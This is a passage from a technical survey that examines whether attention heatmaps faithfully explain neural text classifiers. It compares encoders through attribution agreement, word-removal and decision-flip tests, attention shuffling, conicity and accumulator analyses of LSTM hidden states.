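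How closely attention should agree with gradient and word-deletion scores seems to depend on the model. If the model adds up separate contributions from each word, the words have a natural ranking by importance, and sensible methods should find it. But when words combine, as in "not good", several rankings can be equally defensible. Contextualised encoders exist largely to capture such combinations, so we should expect some disagreement between methods when a model uses one.

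But some of the disagreement is error. The Amsterdam group used 250 samples for LIME in its first paper and 1,000 in its second. For the LSTM on IMDB, the τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65, while the figures that did not involve LIME stayed the same. The earlier disagreement probably came more from too few samples than from two valid but different explanations of the model.

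*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's output among the inputs by passing shares back through the network. A recent version for transformers splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. If a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 when it multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 when it multiplies 3 and 4 first. Both orders compute the same function, so the different shares cannot reflect a difference in what the network computes.

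The same paper also casts doubt on using gradient and deletion scores to judge attention. For BERT, Integrated Gradients had an average Pearson correlation with leave-one-out scores of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB, while attention rollout had 0.08 and 0.04. Jain and Wallace could defend their test by pointing out that gradient and deletion scores largely agreed with each other, but this defence doesn't work for BERT, at least with Integrated Gradients. A form of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants matched the leave-one-out scores best, with correlations of 0.52 on SST and 0.26 on IMDB. This lends some support to Jain and Wallace's decision to hold the weights fixed.

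Leave-one-out scores are not a gold standard either. You and colleagues also removed words cumulatively, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measured how far apart the resulting outputs were. A larger difference means the method better separates important words from unimportant ones. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14, against 6.75 for the LRP variant with constant attention. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word alone may change very little.

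Gradient and word-deletion scores may become less reliable as an encoder mixes more information between words, which would affect comparisons between encoders. Jukić and colleagues tested this by training models with a penalty for hidden states that differ from the embedding of their own word. With the penalty, the average τ between attribution methods rose for the LSTM on all four of their datasets. On SST, it rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for the LSTM and from 0.15 to 0.33 for DistilBERT. They conclude that mixing probably causes both the unreliable attention weights and the disagreement between other methods. If so, part of the gap that Jain and Wallace found between the LSTM and the average encoder may come from poorer measurements of the LSTM, and not only from poorer attention heatmaps.

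It is unlikely to account for the whole gap on film reviews, where the five methods still agree with each other fairly well on the LSTM. LIME, which uses no gradients, agrees with the other four at a τ of 0.44 to 0.65, while attention agrees with the five at 0.11 to 0.25. The methods could all share the same mistake, but Neely and colleagues considered that unlikely for mostly unrelated algorithms. For DistilBERT, a low τ is almost no evidence about attention, because any of the other methods would also score low.

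## Removing the most attended words until the prediction changes

A removal test takes out the most attended parts of a text first and continues until the predicted class changes. If the prediction depended on those parts, it should change soon. The test does not need a second attribution method as its standard. Two studies ran it with several encoders. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states at the attention layer, and Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words from the input. In both studies, changing the prediction took more removals when the encoder was contextualised. These results are hard to interpret because an early change may mean either that attention found the important words or that almost any removal would have changed the prediction.

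### Hidden states removed at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets. Yahoo Answers has questions on ten topics, and the other three have reviews whose ratings the model must predict. For each dataset they built flat models, in which attention weights every word in the text, and hierarchical ones based on Yang and colleagues' network, in which the final attention layer weights whole sentences. They built each design with a bidirectional GRU, a CNN or no encoder, for a total of 24 models. They tested only the final attention layer.

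The table gives the accuracy of the flat models, in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | GRU | CNN | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

Without an encoder, accuracy was 3.2 points lower on Yahoo Answers and 6.4 points lower on Amazon. Dropping the encoder to get a more readable heatmap therefore makes the model less accurate, at least on datasets like these.

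For each test text, Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one at a time until the predicted class changed. They repeated this with four rankings:

- by attention weight, highest first
- by gradient, which here measures how strongly the probability of the predicted class responds to a small change in the attention weight (not in the word)
- by the product of weight and gradient
- at random.

If the predicted class was still the same with one state left, they removed that state too and gave the final layer a vector of zeros. They excluded texts whose predicted class did not change even then.

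A late flip does not necessarily mean that attention ranked the states badly. As in the earlier derivation, the model's score for each class is a weighted average of position scores, and removing states changes only the weights. Suppose that every hidden state in a review would, on its own, lead the model to predict four stars. Four stars then has the highest score at every position, and therefore in any weighted average of the positions. No order of removal can change the prediction before the last state is gone, so all four rankings receive the worst possible result. An encoder that spreads the evidence to every position produces this situation.

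It seems to have been common for the prediction to change only after nearly every state was removed. Serrano and Smith present most of their results as box plots, so there are few exact figures. But for several combinations of model and ranking, all with encoders, the median or even the lower quartile of the fraction removed is 1 or very close to 1, which means at least half of those texts kept their predicted class until almost nothing was left. This is especially striking in the flat models, where attention usually covers hundreds of words and the softmax gives most of them tiny weights.

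The flat CNN models needed far fewer words removed before their predictions changed than the flat GRU models did, and the models with no encoder needed fewer still. On Amazon, with no encoder, more than half of the words had to be removed in only 12.4% of texts under the slowest ranking and 0.5% under the fastest. Serrano and Smith take this as support for their hypothesis that recurrent encoders spread the signal across positions.

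The GRU and the CNN differed much less in the hierarchical models. The texts average between 4 and 16 sentences, and the CNN's window takes in up to two sentences on either side, so it covers a large part of a typical text. If the encoder's reach delays the flips, the two encoders should be more alike here.

In models with an encoder, attention ranked words clearly less well than the gradient. In each of these 16 models, the gradient ranking changed the prediction with fewer words removed than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of them, the gradient ranking required fewer removals for more than half of all texts. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although ranking words by the product of the two often required fewer removals than either.

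In 14 of the 24 models, removing the state with the largest attention weight changed the prediction more often than removing the state with the largest gradient. Attention was thus fairly good at finding a single state whose removal changed the prediction, when there was one, but it did worse than the gradient when several states had to be removed.

Part of the reason may be that attention weights have no sign. A review can contain one state that supports a rating of eight and another that supports a rating of three, both with large weights. If the model predicts eight, removing the second state strengthens that prediction. The gradient is higher for the state that supports the prediction, so ranking by gradient puts that state first for removal.

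Often no single state determined the prediction. In the hierarchical GRU models, 84% to 90% of predictions stayed the same whether the most attended sentence or a random one was removed. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

### Words removed from the input

Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five encoders on five of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets: SST, IMDB, the tweets about drug side effects, the business and world news, and the anemia discharge summaries. They trained each model three times with additive attention and three times with scaled dot-product attention. Their paper is mainly about a training change called Task-Scaling, but the figures below are for the models trained without it.

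Deleting a word means running the whole model again on a shorter text. With a word-by-word encoder, this has the same effect as removing the word's hidden state. With a contextualised encoder, deletion also removes the evidence that the encoder copied from the word into other hidden states. If the prediction changes only after many deletions, this is therefore better evidence that the attention ranking missed the important words than a similar result from removing hidden states, unless the text itself repeats the evidence.

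The table shows averages over the datasets and both kinds of attention.

| Encoder | Words removed before a flip, ranked by weight | Flips from removing the top word, ranked by weight | Flips from removing the top word, ranked by weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| GRU | 57% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| LSTM | 56% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| CNN | 45% | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| MLP | 41% | 8.0% | 13.7% |

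The encoders rank roughly as the mixing hypothesis predicts, with the CNN and the MLP ahead of the recurrent encoders and BERT last. The CNN beats the MLP on the top word but not on the share of words removed.

The figures for the top word deserve less weight than the others. They are all small, and nearly half of the average comes from one dataset, SST. Sentences in SST are about 20 words long, and deleting the top word changed 16.7% of predictions. On the other four datasets, it changed between 3.0% and 6.6%.

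The type of attention matters as well as the encoder. The average share of words removed was 44% with additive attention and 60% with scaled dot-product attention. This gap is about as large as the one between the MLP and BERT. Both attention layers produce the same kind of heatmap, so a reader cannot tell which one produced it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that the attention layer becomes more important to a model when the encoder supplies less context. With an MLP, the model combines words only in the attention layer, so it has to use the weights to favour some words over others. An LSTM can do part of that selection earlier, which would make the attention weights matter less. In Jain and Wallace's explanation, the weights over an LSTM may still matter a great deal, but they belong to hidden states that no longer stand for single words. Deleting words cannot show which explanation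 is right, because either would leave the heatmap a poor guide to which words to delete.

### What the gradient repairs

Ranking words by attention weight times gradient widens the gap between encoders. With this ranking, only 17% of the words must be removed to change the MLP's prediction, compared with 27% for the CNN, 43% for the GRU, 44% for the LSTM and 52% for BERT. The difference between the LSTM and the MLP grows from 15 to 27 percentage points.

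The mathematics of the attention layer suggests why. Let w be the weights of the final layer, signed so that a higher score favours the predicted class. With two classes, the gradient of that class's probability with respect to α_t is

∂ŷ/∂α_t = ŷ(1 − ŷ) (w · h_t).

Because the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is the same at every position, ranking by weight times gradient is equivalent to ranking by α_t (w · h_t), the amount that hidden state t adds to the score. This amount reflects how much evidence the state carries and which class the evidence favours, while a plain attention weight reflects neither.

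Multiplying by the gradient thus gives a better measure of how much h_t mattered in all three models, but it doesn't make h_t represent word t any better. The ranking of words therefore improves greatly only if each hidden state corresponds to one word. This is already the case with an MLP, where the share of words removed before the prediction changes falls by 24 points, compared with 12 points for an LSTM and 7 for BERT.

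By the same figures, ordinary attention heatmaps perform poorly over an MLP. Deleting words in order of attention weight changes the prediction only after 41% of the text is gone, compared with 17% for a better ranking. Mixing between words can't explain this gap, because an MLP processes each word separately and each weight therefore belongs to the right word.

The two studies also disagree here. In Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients. For Chrysostomou and Aletras's MLP, changing the prediction required removing 21% of the words when they were ranked by gradient alone, half as many as when they were ranked by attention weight. The two studies' removal methods are equivalent for these encoders, so they don't explain the disagreement. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the length of the texts and the training of the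 embeddings, since Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the embeddings fixed. Each result may hold only for the kind of model that produced it.

### Some classifiers change their minds easily

If a classifier is brittle, so that small changes to the text often change its prediction, the prediction will flip early however the words are ranked for removal. When Serrano and Smith took away the encoder, removing words in random order also mostly flipped decisions sooner, which they read as evidence of more brittle decision boundaries. The effect was greatest on the Amazon dataset, where taking away the encoder also reduced accuracy the most.

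They suggest this is because, without an encoder, the word embeddings have to encode the decision themselves. This is easy enough when classifying topics, because words like "basketball" and "computer" are strong clues, but words like "love" do little to separate a rating of eight from a rating of nine. Amazon also has more than twice as many documents per distinct word as any other dataset, so each embedding has to serve many reviews with conflicting ratings.

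Even two classifiers with perfect explanations can get different results. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models that each add up the contributions of four features, which can be thought of as words. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Both models output 1.0, and they are simple enough that the correct ranking of the features is known.

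Suppose the predicted class changes when the output falls below 0.5. If words are deleted in the correct order, the first model's prediction changes after two deletions (50% of the words) and the second's after one (25%). The explanations are equally faithful, and the counts differ only because the second model relies on fewer words. Redundancy also affects the count, because if either of two words is enough to keep the output high, both must be deleted before the class changes.

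Edin and colleagues used a related measure, the average drop in a model's output as the top-ranked words are removed. On the same short reviews, its highest possible value averaged about 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another. Rescaling the scores to each model's own limits often changed the ranking of the models, but mostly didn't change the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On news articles, for example, the τ between the old and new rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip measures have the same flaw, because a model's prediction will flip sooner if it relies on fewer words.

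This is a serious objection to comparing the rows of the table above. An MLP that depends on a few words and an LSTM that depends on many could produce the same gap even if their heatmaps were equally faithful.

For the top-word test, it would help to know how many predictions could have been changed by deleting a single word. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) reports this ceiling for a new kind of transformer. In 53% of cases, there was at least one word whose deletion changed the answer, and deleting the word that the paper's method ranked first changed it in 44%. Chrysostomou and Aletras don't report a ceiling, so their 4.8% for BERT and 8.0% for the MLP could be the same share of the predictions that a single deletion could have changed in each model.

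Decision flips also depend on which class a model favours by default. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) points out that a flip is less likely if the model already gives the predicted class to an empty text. This may be why, on average, 88% of the words in a tweet about side effects had to be removed before the prediction changed, compared with 45% for SST sentences of similar length. If a model predicts "no side effect" for an empty tweet, deleting words from a tweet that doesn't mention one is unlikely to change the prediction, however good the ranking is.

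Chan and colleagues also tested the two flip measures. They paired explanations from standard attribution methods with random scores for the same texts and counted how often each measure rated the real explanation higher. The share-of-words measure did so in 68% of cases for BERT and 64% for a CNN. The top-word measure did so in only 8% and 10%, mainly because deleting one word usually doesn't change the prediction under either explanation. Both did worse than most of the measures based on changes in probability.

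So a flip is weak evidence about the heatmap for a single text. Averages over thousands of texts are less noisy, and it is mildly reassuring that the share-of-words measure was about equally discriminating for BERT and the CNN. But averaging doesn't correct for a systematic difference in how easily the models flip.

### Other rankings of the same models

Comparing several rankings on the same model is a partial check, because brittleness should affect all of them. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words for their ordinary models in three ways that do not use attention weights as scores: word omission (leave-one-out), Integrated Gradients, and input times gradient, which multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient.

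The paper reports these results separately for each dataset and type of attention. The last three columns below are averages of those figures, and the first two repeat the attention rankings for comparison. All numbers are percentages of words removed before the prediction changed.

| Encoder | Attention weight | Weight × gradient | Word omission | Integrated Gradients | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
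| BERT | 59 | 52 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| GRU | 57 | 43 | 41 | 31 | 36 |
| LSTM | 56 | 44 | 42 | 33 | 41 |
| CNN | 45 | 27 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MLP | 41 | 17 | 36 | 22 | 22 |

The cleanest comparison is between the LSTM and the CNN. When words are ranked by omission, the two models need almost the same number of deletions, so the LSTM's predictions do not seem much harder to change. But the LSTM needs 11 points more when words are ranked by attention weight, and a difference in brittleness alone would not produce that pattern.

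The role of brittleness in the gap between the LSTM and the MLP depends on the control. The LSTM needs 15 points more than the MLP when words are ranked by attention, 6 points more with word omission and 11 points more with Integrated Gradients. If Integrated Gradients better measures how easily the models' predictions change, brittleness could account for most of the gap in plain attention, but less than half of the 27-point gap in weight times gradient.

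The order of the methods within each row is harder to attribute to brittle models. Weight times gradient is the best of the five rankings for the MLP and level with Integrated Gradients for the CNN. For the LSTM and the GRU, it is 11 or 12 points behind Integrated Gradients and slightly behind word omission. A brittle model would lower every number in its row, but there is no obvious reason why it would move an attention-based ranking from near the bottom to the top. Edin and colleagues found that the order of methods within a model is fairly stable, which makes that order the most trustworthy part of the comparison.

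Plain attention weights give the worst ranking in every row but one. On this evidence, an MLP improves ordinary heatmaps but does not make them good.

The exception is BERT, where input times gradient does worse than attention and Integrated Gradients does hardly any better. Word omission needed to delete only 44% of the words, so smaller sets of decisive words existed, but the gradient methods failed to find them too. You et al. similarly found that Integrated Gradients for BERT had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores. Attention's poor result on BERT is therefore weak evidence about attention in particular.

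The discharge summaries also make BERT's figures harder to compare with the other models'. They average 2,180 words, but BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces (words or fragments of words), so Chrysostomou and Aletras gave it only the first 256 and the last 256 of each summary. BERT's explanations therefore covered a much shorter text than the other models', and its predictions on this dataset were less accurate. But the truncation does not explain why so many words had to be removed before BERT's prediction changed, because its average for Integrated Gradients rises from 55% to about 60% when the discharge summaries are left out.

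Leaving out the tweets changes the comparison more. The averages for Integrated Gradients become 20% for the LSTM, 19% for the GRU, 14% for the CNN and 16% for the MLP. The gap between the LSTM and the MLP shrinks from 11 points to 4, so much of the apparent difference in brittleness comes from one dataset whose predictions are unusually hard to change. The paper does not break down the attention rankings by both encoder and dataset, so it is unclear how much of the attention gap would remain without the tweets.

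These controls also have weaknesses. Word omission, like any leave-one-out score, undervalues redundant words. Integrated Gradients may be less accurate for an LSTM than for an MLP, in which case subtracting its gap would remove part of the effect that mixing has on attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not include random deletion, a simpler baseline that Serrano and Smith used.

Accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap between the LSTM and the MLP, because the two score within two points of each other on four of the five datasets. But BERT was far more accurate than the others on SST, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of about 0.90 compared with 0.76 for the MLP, and a stronger model's predictions may well be harder to change.

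### Deleted words leave unnatural texts

Bastings and Filippova's warning about unnatural input applies to all these word-deletion results. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that scores from shortened texts partly reflect chance factors such as the model's random initial weights, because training didn't teach the model how to handle such texts.

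They measured this by removing random words from the input of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in five different ways. Cutting words out of the text, as Chrysostomou and Aletras do, sometimes reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.7 points more than hiding the same words from self-attention. Training new BERT models on shortened texts as well as complete ones improved accuracy on shortened texts by as much as 22.9 points. Scores on a test that removes the top-ranked words fell by up to 24 points, which implies that much of the original effect came from the models' reactions to strange input.

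Unnatural input probably affects encoders unequally. An MLP ignores word order, so it treats a shortened review as a smaller collection of familiar words, while an LSTM or BERT has to process broken sentences. Chan and colleagues expect removals to affect BERT dramatically because deleting a few important words alters every hidden state. But if broken sentences made predictions erratic, the predictions of contextualised encoders should flip early, and in Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests they flip late. Unnatural input may be hiding part of the gap between encoders. It could also widen the gap if models tend to keep their original prediction when they cannot interpret the text.

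A gentler form of deletion keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and may look more faithful for that reason. Their correction adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They designed it for large language models such as Llama and Mistral, so removal tests are still difficult to make fair for models newer than the classifiers in this debate.

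Retraining is another way to avoid unnatural input. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, replaced the 10% of words ranked most important in every text with a mask symbol and trained a new model on the masked texts. They used the new model to rank the remaining words, masked another 10%, and repeated the process until no words were left. If the ranking identifies useful words, accuracy should fall faster than when random words are masked. Ranking again at each step also deals with redundancy, because once "terrible" is masked, a faithful ranking should move "awful" to the top.

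They used Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM and eight datasets. They scored each ranking on a scale where 0% means it did no better than masking words at random, and 100% means accuracy fell immediately to that of a model that sees only masks. Attention scored 29.8% on IMDB, 36.5% on natural language inference and 66.5% on the diabetes summaries. It was among the best of the four rankings they tested on every dataset except SST, where it scored 15.7% and Integrated Gradients scored 37.8%. On the anemia summaries, attention scored 7.6%, barely distinguishable from random masking.

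Attention over an LSTM does considerably better in these results than in the decision-flip test. But decision flips concern the words that one trained model used for one prediction, while retraining measures whether the highlighted words carry information that a new model of the same design would need. Attention could do well on retraining by highlighting generally useful words, even if the original model had relied on others for a particular text. Madsen and colleagues did not test attention over an MLP, so their experiment cannot show whether a simpler encoder would have scored higher.

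## Why shuffling attention over LSTM states often changes little

When Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights over a bidirectional LSTM's hidden states but kept the text and the states the same, the model's output often barely changed. Attention was a more reliable explanation with the "average" encoder.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports that shuffling the attention weights 100 times on a movie review containing "what a waste of time" changed the model's prediction by a median of 0.006. Shuffling nearly equal weights would do little with any encoder, so the paper also plots the median change against each text's largest original weight. Many texts in which one word had a large weight still showed only a small change.

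Some of these changes are larger than they look. The model gave that review an output of 0.01, and probabilities that close to 0 change little when the score behind them shifts. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 means the score rose by about 0.48, which would be enough to move an undecided prediction from 0.50 to 0.62. If an LSTM is more confident than a word-by-word model, its output will therefore look steadier under shuffling even if its scores shift by the same amount.

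A position's score is the score the model would give with all the attention on that position. Randomly shuffling the attention weights over T positions gives each position an expected weight of 1/T, so the expected output score is the unweighted average of the position scores. When one weight dominates, each shuffle moves it to a random position, and the output is roughly that position's score. Shuffling therefore changes the output little if all the position scores are similar, but changes it more if the originally attended positions have unusual scores.

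The diabetes task is an example of the second case. The word "diabetic" in a discharge summary is nearly enough to determine the diabetes label, and Jain and Wallace found that shuffling attention changed the output a great deal for patients with that label. Tutek and Šnajder report that on this dataset every change they made to an LSTM's attention weights, whether shuffling them or making them equal, reduced the F1 score to 0. The summaries average 1,858 words, so a shuffle is unlikely to put a large weight on the few positions that matter. An LSTM can evidently keep evidence in a few positions when doing so helps with the task.

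### Hidden states that point the same way

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) explains geometrically why shuffling the attention weights often changes little. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the vector c is a convex combination of the hidden states. If the states all point in nearly the same direction, c points that way too, whatever the weights are.

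They measure this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean:

conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄), where h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t.

Across 14 test sets, the conicity of LSTM states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. The random values vary mainly because the texts differ in length. If T vectors of equal magnitude are at right angles to each other, their conicity is 1/√T, which is about 0.23 for a 19-word sentence and 0.02 for a discharge summary.

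LSTM states are clearly far from random, but they are more spread out than the phrase "a narrow cone", used by Mohankumar and colleagues, suggests. Conicity on the IMDB film reviews was 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° from the mean, so two states on opposite sides of the cone are roughly at right angles to each other.

Conicity also counts differences that have no effect on the prediction. With two classes and a linear final layer, the score depends only on the hidden states' component along a single direction, w. States can differ in any direction perpendicular to w without changing the score, or point broadly the same way and still differ along w. The diabetes summaries had a conicity of 0.61, higher than the 0.53 for Yelp reviews, even though shuffling attention makes the diabetes predictions much worse.

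The same pattern appears in tasks with two texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled the attention weights of bidirectional recurrent models on several kinds of task. The table compares the resulting losses with Mohankumar and colleagues' conicity figures for the same datasets. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained separate models.

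| Dataset | Texts per example | LSTM conicity | Conicity of random directions | Accuracy lost by shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| IMDB | 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| SNLI | 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 41.0 |
| CNN news questions | 2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67.8 |

Conicity is somewhat lower for the pairs of texts, but not by enough to explain losses eight or more times as large. The design of the models explains them better. In Vashishth and colleagues' SNLI model, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. When they trained the model with equal weights, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. This drop shows that the model needs attention to use the second sentence, but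 it is little evidence of whether the weights are on the right words.

Similarity between the states probably contributes to the result for single texts. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to have less similar states, shuffling changed the outputs considerably more. But conicity alone poorly predicts how much shuffling will change the outputs.

They also found that attention over ordinary LSTM states often goes to punctuation. On Yelp, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention, so the average mark got about three times as much attention as the average word. The figures were 10.5% and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% on pairs of Quora questions.

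Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. The state at a full stop could be an especially good summary because it follows a finished sentence, which would justify giving it more attention. Alternatively, the states may be so interchangeable that training doesn't discourage putting weight on punctuation. In both cases, readers can learn almost nothing about which words mattered from a heatmap that shades a full stop.

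### The answer at almost every position

Tutek and Šnajder convert the score at each position to a probability and average these probabilities over the text, using only texts the model classifies correctly. If only a few words matter and the evidence stays at their positions, most of these probabilities should be near 0.5. If the encoder has copied the answer to every position, most should be near the model's final probability.

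The table gives their results for single-layer bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention. F1 is in percentage points. The last two columns give the mutual information between word embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other.

| Dataset | Average words | Average probability from one position | F1 lost by shuffling | Mutual information, plain LSTM | Mutual information, embedding added to state |
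|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 31 | 0.887 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 0.811 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| SST | 17 | 0.712 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| IMDB | 234 | 0.625 | 13.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 0.568 | 22.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

On AG News, a typical position is enough to classify the article with some confidence, even if the word there is "the" or "said". On SST the average is lower, but in the sentence that Tutek and Šnajder plot, most words give nearly the same probability as the full model. They believe this happens only when the model is confident. In another sentence, where the model was unsure, the positions looked much the same as in models trained to prevent copying.

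The averages for IMDB and the anemia summaries are much closer to 0.5, so it would be an exaggeration to say that every position in these texts contains the answer. Shuffling also has a larger effect on these datasets. The two measures agree fairly well overall, except on 20 Newsgroups, which has only 334 test posts.

As in the removal tests, if every position favours the predicted class, even slightly, no set of weights can change the prediction, though the model's confidence may fall a long way. F1 does not measure this fall, so Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling of text* (2022), adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome.

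The thesis distinguishes two problems in the encoder. In "lateral information leakage", information from neighbouring states overpowers information from the word itself. In "vertical information blockage", the LSTM's gates erase the word's own information. Training a model only to classify texts does nothing to prevent either problem. For example, the states for "film" and "director" can become indistinguishable without hurting classification if neither word helps to tell a good review from a bad one.

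Tutek and Šnajder use mutual information to measure how much of a word's embedding is retained in its hidden state. They took 1,000 frequent words, grouped up to a million of their embeddings and hidden states into 1,000 clusters each, and calculated how well the cluster of one predicts the cluster of the other. For comparison, they also added each word's embedding directly to its hidden state, and they consider the resulting score close to the best realistic one. The plain LSTM reached 35% to 49% of that score on four datasets and 71% on the anemia summaries.

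Low mutual information can also occur without mixing. A word-by-word encoder could map "terrible" and "awful" to the same vector, which would lose the word's identity but keep its evidence in the right position. Tutek and Šnajder do not report the mutual information for such an encoder. The position scores are better evidence of mixing, because a word-by-word encoder gives "the" the same score in every text, and that score cannot favour the correct class in both positive and negative reviews.

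### A running total of the evidence

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) suggests why the hidden states at so many positions contain the answer. The researchers trained LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks, all without an attention layer, to classify reviews, then examined how the hidden state changed as each network read a text.

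The state moved mostly along a line. Words like "amazing" pushed it towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The line was aligned with the direction the final layer uses for its prediction, so the state's position along it was a running total of the evidence. Two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variation in an LSTM's states on Yelp reviews. The states of untrained networks varied in many more dimensions, so the pattern depends on training, not just on the architecture.

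Such a network leaves the current total at every neutral word. Now suppose that both directions of a bidirectional LSTM keep a perfect total. If word t carries evidence e_t, the forward state at t contains e_1 + … + e_t and the backward state contains e_t + … + e_T. A linear final layer adds the two, so the position score is

p_t = E + e_t, where E = e_1 + … + e_T.

Every position has the evidence from the whole text, with its own word counted twice. Averaging the position scores with the attention weights gives

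f = E + Σ_t α_t e_t.

Attention controls only the second term. In the earlier example, the words in "The terrible film" have evidence of 0, 4 and 0, and attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The score is 4 + 2 = 6, which gives a probability of 0.998. Moving all the attention to "the" reduces the score to 4 and the probability to 0.982. Without mixing, the same change lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.50.

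The influence of word t's evidence in this model is 1 + α_t. A word with a weight of 0.5 therefore has one and a half times the influence of a word with a weight of zero, but the heatmap shows the first word dark and the second blank. The heatmap still ranks the words correctly. Shuffling the weights can thus change little even when they favour the right words, because the real differences in influence are much smaller than the heatmap suggests.

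Real LSTMs are not perfect accumulators. If they were, attention would matter least in long reviews with many opinionated words, because E would keep growing while the second term could never exceed the evidence from the strongest word. Tutek and Šnajder instead found that datasets with longer texts were more fragile, which may be because LSTM memory is imperfect. In Maheswaranathan and colleagues' Yelp model, the most durable trace lasted about 1,000 words and the next two lasted about 100. The longest of these easily covers an average Yelp review of 175 words, but not a discharge summary of 1,900. Their networks also had to carry the evidence to the final state, because they made the prediction from that state. An LSTM with attention has less need to do so, since the attention layer can retrieve evidence from anywhere in the text.

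### Deeper LSTMs

If mixing information across positions makes attention weights less important, adding a second LSTM layer should make them even less important, because it mixes more. In the first layer, the forward half of a state depends only on the words up to that position. The second layer reads states that already include both directions, so each half of its output can depend on the whole text.

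Tutek and Šnajder trained LSTMs with one, two and three layers and shuffled the attention weights of each. The table shows the resulting drop in F1, in points.

| Dataset | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The loss from shuffling attention shrinks with every added layer on all four datasets. Before shuffling, F1 on IMDB was almost identical for the three depths (88.3, 88.4 and 88.5), so the deeper models were not better or worse classifiers overall. This looks like a dose-response relationship and is some of the most direct evidence that the encoder itself makes the attention weights matter less.

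Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, since they reused settings chosen for single-layer models and did not carefully study each factor. Another possible explanation, which the table cannot rule out, is that deeper models learned flatter attention, and shuffling nearly equal weights has little effect. In Tutek and Šnajder's early experiments with dot-product attention, the weights always converged to equal values, and no modification changed the F1 score until they altered the starting values of the query. The loss of exactly 0.0 on 20 Newsgroups could have the same cause. Reporting the largest weight in each text, as Jain and Wallace did, would help distinguish flat weights from similar states as the cause.

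### Wrong, or only not needed

A prediction can survive shuffling because the text repeats its evidence, even if the encoder doesn't mix information between words. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of a review that calls the film terrible, the acting lame and the writing bad. If a word-by-word model gives each of those three words a score of 4 for "negative" and every other word 0, any set of positive weights produces a score above 0. Shuffling can therefore reduce the model's confidence but cannot change its decision. A heatmap that shades only "terrible" would be incomplete, but it would correctly identify a word that contributed to the prediction.

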